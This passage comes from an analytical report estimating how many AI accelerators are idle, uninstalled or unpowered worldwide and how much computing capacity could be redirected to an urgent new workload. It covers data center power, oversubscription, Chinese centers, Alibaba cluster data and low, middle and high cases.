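Another test is to compare the power all this hardware would need with the power data centers have. At $3 million and 142 kilowatts a rack, $560 billion would buy about 187,000 racks. These would need 26.5 gigawatts (GW), or about 33 GW with cooling and losses in the power supply. This estimate is rough because some of the money went on TPUs, older GPUs and network equipment.

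If half the hardware were not running, AI data centers would be using at most about 17 GW. Estimates of how much data center capacity has opened differ too much to show whether half is the right share. In March 2026, Zitron estimated that the capacity opened in 2025 amounted to about 3 GW of computing equipment, according to a summary on daily.dev, *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*. At that pace, most of the chips sold would have no data center to run in.

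The research firm SemiAnalysis gives much larger numbers. It expects 51 GW of new data center capacity outside China in 2027, roughly double the 2026 amount, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech's Big Plans*. That implies about 25 GW in 2026. If two thirds of that were for AI, construction in 2026 alone would provide the 17 GW, and sites that opened earlier would bring the total well above it. However, some of the buildings that open in 2026 will stay partly empty for months, and the forecast for that year may be too high.

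Satellite images support the higher estimates of how much capacity is being built. SemiAnalysis used them to check a widely quoted estimate that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. It found that just two of the largest cloud companies were building more than 5 GW between them. Amazon built a 1 GW campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, between March 2024 and March 2026, although Zitron had doubted whether even hundreds of megawatts were coming online (Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers*). Epoch AI ranks the campus second among operating data centers, and the five largest together have the computing power of 3.9 million H100s (Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*). But images of a building can't show whether every rack inside is installed and running.

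#### Microsoft's two gigawatts

Zitron's most detailed evidence is about Microsoft. He and The Guardian found, through a source who knew Microsoft's GPU capacity, that the company had about 2.2 million chips. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, adds that these chips cost about $50 billion and represent 1.993 GW. He compares that power figure with a Bloomberg report that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of capacity is centered on AI chips. According to Xataka, he thinks Microsoft has another $50 billion to $100 billion of GPUs in boxes, which would be at least as many as it has running.

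The 2 GW probably doesn't include all the power the chips need. It comes to about 900 watts for each of the 2.2 million chips, whereas Colossus 1 has about 1,360 watts per GPU. Zitron calculated the figure from a list of Microsoft's GPUs, so it may leave out the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. *Explained* (Singh, 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPUs use about 40% of a leading AI data center's peak power. On that basis, Microsoft's 2.2 million chips would take up about 5 GW of its 12 GW.

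Zitron also could not confirm at first whether the 2.2 million included GPUs set aside for OpenAI. If it excluded them, some of the chips that seem to be missing are in use by OpenAI. He thinks Bloomberg's 2 GW figure supports his own, but Bloomberg may have counted capacity differently.

Microsoft opened 88 data centers in its 2026 financial year, 31 of them in the last quarter, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году*. Some of the chips that Nadella couldn't plug in a year earlier are probably running by now, although newer ones may be in storage instead.

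#### What rents show, and how long the wait is

The rent for an H100 rose 45% between December 2025 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. This is another sign that working GPUs are scarce, but there could still be a large stock of GPUs that are not running. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya attributes the increase to the shortage of electricity. If he is right, many of the GPUs that are not running could start within a short time as new power arrives, and rents could fall quickly.

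The evidence therefore suggests that the hardware not yet installed, or installed but not running, is worth at least tens of billions of dollars, and quite possibly more than $100 billion. Zitron's figure of $200 billion to $300 billion could be right, but it depends on low estimates of how much capacity has opened.

Chips that are only waiting for installation should be running within weeks or months, but those whose sites have no power could take much longer. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two buildings in Santa Clara, California, each designed for 48 megawatts. Digital Realty applied to build one of them in 2019, and the city's utility doesn't expect to finish upgrading its system until 2028. A Digital Realty spokesman said that a wait of about three years was typical for most of the United States. In northern Virginia,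 the utility has warned that some large sites could wait seven years.

Those two buildings were empty shells with no GPUs in them. A shell accounts for only 20% to 25% of the construction cost, and a developer can wait until the power is certain before spending the rest. A cloud company that has already taken delivery of its racks has much more money tied up, so it has more reason to find another site for them.

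The problem is likely to persist. Morgan Stanley estimates that US data center developers will be 32 GW short of power through 2028, about a third of what they need, according to Singh. Anyone who urgently needs computing and already has a powered building could use the stored racks. But the racks that AWS expected in August alone would need about 300 MW, including cooling, and few owners have an empty site that large.

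### Why installed GPUs can't all work hard at once

Even GPUs that are installed and switched on may not have enough power to all run at full speed at once. Operators often put more servers in a building than it could supply if every server drew its maximum power. This practice, called power oversubscription, works for the same reason as Google's overcommitment of CPUs: peaks rarely coincide. *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, a 2007 study of Google's servers, found that power use peaked at 7% to 16% below the theoretical maximum for a group of several thousand servers, and almost 40% below it for a whole data center.

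If too many servers do peak together, the operator can slow their chips to keep the total within the limit (power capping). Microsoft researchers studied this for AI in *POLCA* (2023). In Microsoft's clusters, inference never drew more than 79% of the power set aside for it, while training reached 97%. In a simulation, the researchers fitted 30% more servers into an inference cluster and slowed some GPUs during the rare peaks, with very little effect on users.

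The extra servers become a problem if somebody wants to switch the whole cluster to training. Rod Evans, a vice president at Nvidia, said in October 2026 that a customer with a contract for 100 megawatts gets 93 megawatts "with a bit of luck", and even less at certain times of day (TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). He also put the losses from cooling and from distributing and converting power at 20%, which leaves about 74 megawatts for the racks.

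That is enough to run 524 GB300 racks at their maximum of 142 kilowatts. If the company expects the racks to do only inference and to peak at 79% of their maximum, it can install 663. In an emergency, it might want to use all 663 for a training run that draws 97% of their maximum, but it would have enough power for only 540. The other 123 racks, with almost 9,000 GPUs, would have to stay off, or all the racks would have to run more slowly.

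Slowing every chip is usually better than turning some off, because running a GPU slightly below its top speed cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its performance. The company might therefore lose less computing than the 19% it would lose by turning off 123 racks. At oversubscribed sites, an estimate that multiplies the number of idle GPUs by their full speed will be too high. Not every site is oversubscribed, though, and one built for training may have almost nothing extra installed.

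Some sites instead leave part of their power unused most of the time because, as Evans noted, companies design data centers for peak loads and outages. An operator could use this power to run more chips in normal conditions if it could shut them down as soon as a power line or a cooling unit failed. Like other kinds of headroom, the power would suit work that can be interrupted. It would be available immediately if the site already had the chips, whereas raising the site's power limit could require the same grid upgrades that new buildings wait years for.

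### China's underused data centers

In China, the problem has been data centers with power and chips but too few customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported utilization of around 20% to 30%. These figures seem to measure mainly how much capacity had customers, so they aren't comparable with Cast AI's 5%, which measures how busy rented machines were.

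Local governments had encouraged the building boom after ChatGPT appeared, and some developers with little experience of AI joined in for the subsidies and cheap loans. Many built in western and central provinces, where land and electricity are cheap but most users are far away. The distance matters little for training, but it slows down services that have to answer quickly. Demand then shifted from training toward inference, which left some centers too far from users and with unsuitable equipment. US export controls had also restricted the supply of Nvidia's best chips, so some centers used slower chips or mixed several types that don't run the same software.

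The Chinese government responded with a plan to connect the centers and sell their unused capacity through a national network. Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working on the plan with the three state telecommunications companies and aimed to have common standards for connecting public computing centers by 2028. A network would make unused machines easier to find, but it wouldn't shorten the distance between the centers and their users or let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on Huawei's.

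It is unclear how much of this capacity was still unused in late 2026, because demand for AI has grown a great deal since the reports and some of the centers may have found customers or closed. Even in 2025, a large Chinese company's own cluster could be well used. For example, Alibaba's cluster had a job on 93% of its GPUs that year.

The unused Chinese machines have power and nobody is using them, so they are closer to true spare capacity than dark GPUs are. A customer whose software already ran on the chips could start within days, but one that had to adapt it might need months, as Alibaba's engineers did before departments would accept the XPU-A. The centers would be most useful for batch jobs that fit within one site, such as generating data.

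Even if most of the centers in China were still empty, they wouldn't add much to the world's supply, because Chinese companies have far less computing capacity than the large US cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that closing much of the gap would take millions of chips, more than smuggling is likely to have supplied. To use the centers, a foreign government would also need China's permission and would have to be willing to send its data there.

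## How much could be redirected without displacing anything?

An operator can find accelerators for an urgent newcomer in several places, and in most of them somebody else loses something.

| Where the machines come from | Who loses | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with no job that nobody needs as headroom | Nobody | Nothing |
| Spot jobs | Users who accepted interruptions for a discount | Time, and any unsaved work |
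| Idle machines that a customer holds | The customer, if it needs them back early | Time, until the borrower leaves |
| Internal research that can wait | Researchers | Days or weeks on their projects |
| Live services | The people using them | Fast answers, or any answer at all |

Only the machines in the top row are spare capacity. Spot users have agreed to be interrupted, but stopping their jobs still delays their results. It can also delay other jobs, because a stopped job goes back into the queue and may take the next free machine, which another job would otherwise have used.

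### The calculation for one fleet

For a fleet of N accelerators, spare capacity is roughly

N × u × f − H

where u is the share with no job, f is the share of those that a job of the needed size can use, and H is the number that must stay free as headroom.

Li and colleagues found that, on average, 7% of Alibaba's 155,410 GPUs had no job, or about 10,900. In their test, 28% of idle GPUs couldn't serve a request for a full machine with eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores. If that share applies to the 10,900, about 7,800 could serve such requests, or 5% of the fleet.

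How much headroom Alibaba needs is harder to estimate. If it kept three of every 63 servers free, as Lablup's training cluster does, it would hold back about 7,400 GPUs and have only about 400 to spare. But its scheduler can replace a broken server by stopping a spot job, usually within a minute, so it may need far fewer idle machines. The fleet's spare capacity could therefore be from 0.3% to 5%.

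The 28% is uncertain too, because the test seems to have covered about 32,000 GPUs, possibly including some with spot jobs. If all the GPUs that failed the test were among the 10,900 without a job, only about 1,900 of the 10,900 would be usable for full-machine requests.

The 7% is an average, and the unassigned share varies widely by chip model. At Alibaba, 1% of Nvidia A30s had no job, compared with 5% of H20s, 13% of H800s and 19% of A100s. A new user whose program runs only on H20s would have about 1,300 unassigned chips to draw on, minus any lost to fragmentation or kept as headroom.

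The amount of headroom to subtract also depends on the new job. A job that can save its work and stop within a minute could run on the machines that Alibaba keeps for failures, because it would free them when a server broke. H is close to zero for that job, but not for one that can't stop, which would use up the headroom.

Spot jobs hold another 25% of the fleet, or about 39,000 GPUs, which is five times the 7,800. More than 90% of this spot work is offline inference, so stopping it would mainly delay Alibaba's own engineers, and customers would hardly notice for the first day or two.

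### How much AI computing is running worldwide?

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100e.

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of these were running if chips take three months from sale to first use, and 12 million if they take six. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late that year it took only weeks, though the full delay from sale to first use can be longer.

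Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the running stock at 20.2 million H100e on March 31, 2026. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the running stock would reach about 38 million H100e by the end of November.

The same growth from the end of 2025 gives 29 million if chips take six months to start running and 48 million if nearly every chip sold is already running. Ed Zitron's estimate that half of all chips sold are in storage or without power would give about 24 million.

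Data center power capacity provides a rough check on these totals. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI sites that together have 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. Each H100e takes about 0.85 kilowatts at the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and took an average of about 1.1 kilowatts across OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. At those rates, the 99 sites could power roughly 14 to 19 million H100e. Thousands of smaller data centers hold the rest.

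Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips typically have a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little when most of the stock is less than two years old.

### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below are illustrative, because very few operators publish the share of their machines that have no job.

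| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running stock, H100e | 29 million | 38 million | 48 million |
| Share with no job | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Share of those that the job can use | 72% | 72% | 95% |
| Headroom that must stay, as a share of the stock | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| **Spare capacity, H100e** | **0** | **1.0 million** | **5.9 million** |
| Spare share of the stock | 0% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Share running spot jobs | 5% | 10% | 25% |
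| Spot capacity, H100e | 1.5 million | 3.8 million | 12 million |

The low case assumes that 5% of machines have no job, which is the upper limit for Google's TPU fleet, and that operators keep as much headroom as Lablup's cluster does. The usable idle machines are then 3.6% of the stock, less than the 4.8% that operators need to hold back, so none can be redirected.

The middle case uses Alibaba's averages and about half of Lablup's headroom, assuming that operators can cover the other half by stopping spot jobs. The high case assumes that all fleets have the same share of unassigned machines as Alibaba's H800s. It also assumes that the newcomer needs only one GPU at a time and can leave immediately, so the newcomer requires no headroom of its own. The 25% for spot jobs is Alibaba's figure, while 5% and 10% are guesses for operators that rely less on spot jobs.

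Changing headroom by one percentage point moves the middle result by 380,000 H100e, and changing the unassigned share by one point moves it by about 270,000. Headroom is also the input with the least evidence. Operators occasionally publish figures for spare servers, but they rarely publish how many machines they keep for peaks and growth.

The true figure is probably between the low and middle cases. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, another sign that few operators have many accelerators to spare. Unlike most fleets, Alibaba's also has a large stock of XPU-As that many departments avoid.

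Data on power use, however, suggests that far more than 7% of machines could be without work. AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, which Epoch AI attributes to idle time and maintenance. But a GPU that is generating text can also draw much less than its maximum, so the unused power doesn't show how many machines have no job.

One million H100e is about the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the world's second largest AI data center by computing power. The spare machines, however, would be spread across thousands of buildings and many owners, and their chips would not all run the same software.

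### Idle machines that customers hold

Customers hold some accelerators that sit idle long enough to lend. In the middle case, 83% of the stock is assigned to something other than spot jobs. If 5.5% of that share were idle, as in Nvidia's research clusters before the company began ending inactive jobs, about 1.7 million H100e would be idle. At 24%, the share of deep-idle time in Lei and colleagues' academic cluster, the figure would be 7.6 million, though some of those idle periods are too short for a borrower to use.

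These machines are already under contract, so a newcomer would have to negotiate with many customers. The capacity in the first two rows of the table at the start of this section is simpler to redirect, because the operator can offer it without asking anybody. A few companies control most of that capacity. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

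Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. So a US agency could reach most of the world's capacity by talking to a few domestic companies, while most other governments would need help from abroad.

### Research that can wait

AI developers use much of their computing for research and training. No customer is waiting for the results, so a developer could postpone this work in an emergency. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers had at the end of 2025.

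| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million then running. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and development and half for inference. If the other four did the same, research and training took up about 19% of the running stock. The same share of 38 million is about 7.3 million H100e, seven times the spare capacity in the middle case.

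That estimate relies on how one company, OpenAI, divides its computing between research, training and inference, and the division has been changing. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on inference, according to reports that Epoch AI collected, so research and training made up about 69% of the total. If inference has continued to gain share as more people use AI, less than half of the computing may be going to work that could be postponed in late 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the industry, so the five developers probably hold more than 38% of the stock now.

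Developers could pause much of their research without great loss. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models made up only a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work. Small experiments are easier to pause than a run across thousands of accelerators, which may take an hour to return to full speed.

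A developer that gave up all its research computing for a week would still set its research back by a week. If it did so alone, it would also fall behind its competitors, so it would be more likely to agree if they had to do the same.

The 7.3 million also overlaps with the other groups. Some research runs as spot jobs, and some of the idle machines that customers hold belong to researchers, so adding up all the groups would count some machines twice.

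Developers can't reassign all the inference capacity that runs their models either. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure on machines that Microsoft controls, so Microsoft would decide how to use them in an emergency. Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines would raise OpenAI's computing capacity by about a quarter.

### How the answer depends on the job

Workloads made up of many small, independent jobs can use the most spare capacity. At Alibaba, 95% of idle GPUs could serve a request for one GPU and eight CPU cores. If the jobs can also stop at short notice, the middle case rises from 1.0 million H100e to about 2.5 million, because they can use larger fragments of part-used machines and run on headroom until other users need it.

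A single tightly linked job loses much of its speed when split between cities, so in practice it is limited to what the largest site can provide. The largest, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100e. If 2.5% of that were spare, as in the middle case, the job could use about 37,000 H100e. That is more than twice the number of GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3, but the spare machines might be scattered among other jobs around the site. If one developer's training run filled the whole site, the only unassigned machines would be replacements for broken ones.

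The 10,900 GPUs without a job in Alibaba's records are split among different chip types, which limits how many large jobs they could run. The largest generative AI job in the records used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total. There are enough GPUs without a job to match that number five times over, but only two chip types, the XPU-A and the XPU-E, had as many as 2,000 unassigned on average, and neither comes from Nvidia.

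Zhou and Wu describe the same problem in a replay of 90 minutes of records from a busy cluster, where most of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty eight-GPU machines. Six existing scheduling methods left only 20 to 30 empty, so jobs stayed blocked for the whole 90 minutes. Under most of these methods, the cluster always had more idle GPUs in total than the next job required. Zhou and Wu's own method, which moves running jobs to clear whole machines, reduced the total blocked time to about ten minutes.

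#### An hour or a month

How much capacity could be redirected also depends on how long the new work needs the machines. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to models that few people use and released a service's GPUs whenever no request had arrived for 60 seconds. The GPUs were free for 47.8% of the week. Half of the free periods lasted about a minute or less, but periods of more than an hour made up 59% of the free time.

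A borrower can't tell in advance how long a free period will last. If it starts work as soon as a GPU becomes free, the owner will often want the GPU back within a minute. If it instead waited until the GPU had been free for ten minutes, it would avoid most of these interruptions and still get much of the computing, since shorter periods contain only 21% of the free time. With one-hour jobs, it could use at most 28% of the week, and less in practice because few free periods are an exact number of hours long.

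A month-long job would fare much worse on these GPUs, because the owner reclaimed each one about 99 times a day, or 3,000 times a month. The owner's users would also notice a delay when a request ended a quiet period, because the replay allowed five seconds to restore a service and set no target for response times.

Preparation is often the obstacle to redirecting capacity at an hour's notice, because fetching a model from another region can take longer than that. A new workload therefore needs its software and data already in place. The operator could then use a temporary dip in demand that would be over by the next morning.

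A newcomer that needs machines for a month has to keep them through every daily peak, but it can also wait for new hardware. The running stock grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 8% a month. That monthly increase is roughly 3 million H100e, three times the spare capacity in the middle case. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total.

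Customers have already paid for most of these chips, so redirecting them would postpone the customers' planned work. But it would not interrupt anything already running, and the chips would arrive in large groups of the same type. For a large linked job that can wait a few weeks, a new building is likely to be more useful than thousands of scattered idle machines.

How much capacity could be redirected also depends on the kind of work. H100e counts only peak arithmetic, whereas text generation often depends more on memory and on connections between chips. An Epoch AI index that includes these shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic. An estimate in H100e may therefore understate how much agent work the newest idle machines could do.

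### What if everyone needs more at once?

An emergency that creates an urgent new job may also increase ordinary demand, and operators keep headroom for such increases. At Alibaba, high-priority jobs hold 68% of the GPUs, so a 10% rise in their demand would take another 6.8% of the fleet, which is almost all the GPUs that have no job. If Alibaba also stopped spot jobs, it could cover a rise of up to about 47%, provided the available GPUs were of the right types.

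A failure can have the same effect without any increase in use. If Colossus 2 went offline, up to 1.5 million H100e of work would need to move or wait, which is more than all the spare capacity in the middle case. Training and research might stop until the site recovered, but within minutes operators would start looking for other machines to run live services.

This weakens the case for letting a newcomer use headroom on condition that it can leave quickly. That arrangement works well when servers break one at a time, but in a widespread emergency many owners might want their machines back in the same hour, just when the newcomer needed them most. An estimate for such an emergency should subtract all headroom, even for work that can stop immediately.

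Estimates of how much ordinary demand would rise in a crisis are mostly guesswork, because fleets of this size have existed for only a few years. Some demand might fall, since people may shop less and recommendation models account for 63% of Alibaba's online inference. But departments would probably keep those GPUs until they knew how long the change would last.

Demand was already catching up with supply before any emergency. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Providers can free accelerators quickly by lowering usage limits or giving slower answers, but either would make the service worse for users.

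### Could better software free more than the idle chips?

Software improvements could free far more computing than idle machines provide. If better software raised the average MFU of the accelerators now running from 20% to 22%, they would do 10% more work, equivalent to adding 3.8 million H100e. That is nearly four times the spare capacity in the middle case.

Operators of ordinary servers have already made gains on this scale. At Ant Group, online services use only 22.0% of the available CPU capacity. *Stop Pretending to Be Busy* reports that careful overcommitment lets batch jobs use another 26.8%, so total use more than doubles. Of the capacity the batch jobs use, 67% goes to useful computation, which is 18% of the company's CPU capacity.

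Accelerators are harder to share. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's pooling system, Aegaeon, delivered up to nine times as much useful output as older systems, but the gain would be much smaller for a popular model that already keeps its GPUs busy.

Schedulers could also stop giving GPUs to jobs that are likely to fail. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao trained a program on Alibaba's records to predict whether a job would ever finish loading its software. The program used nine facts known when the job entered the queue, including its type, expected length and GPU model. In a replay where the scheduler first admitted the jobs rated most likely to finish loading, the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6% to 27.2%. Perfect predictions would have cut it to about 18%.

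Across Alibaba's whole fleet, a fall of that size would equal about 25,600 GPUs, more than twice the number with no job. But the replay doesn't show that Alibaba could free that many, because it counts the GPUs assigned to such jobs, not how long the jobs hold them. A job that fails after two minutes would count as much as one that holds the same number of GPUs all day.

In the replay, the GPUs freed by better software went to other jobs in the queue. Large jobs that ran accounted for 63% of the GPUs that large jobs requested, up from 46%. The cluster was as full as before, so to help an outsider, the operator would have to put the outsider's work ahead of its own users' jobs or wait until the queue was empty.

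Time also limits how much could be redirected. An operator that already runs a pooling or Standby system could extend it to a few more services within days, if the services' owners agreed. An operator that had to build and test one first would need months, and by then new chips might have added more capacity than the software could free.
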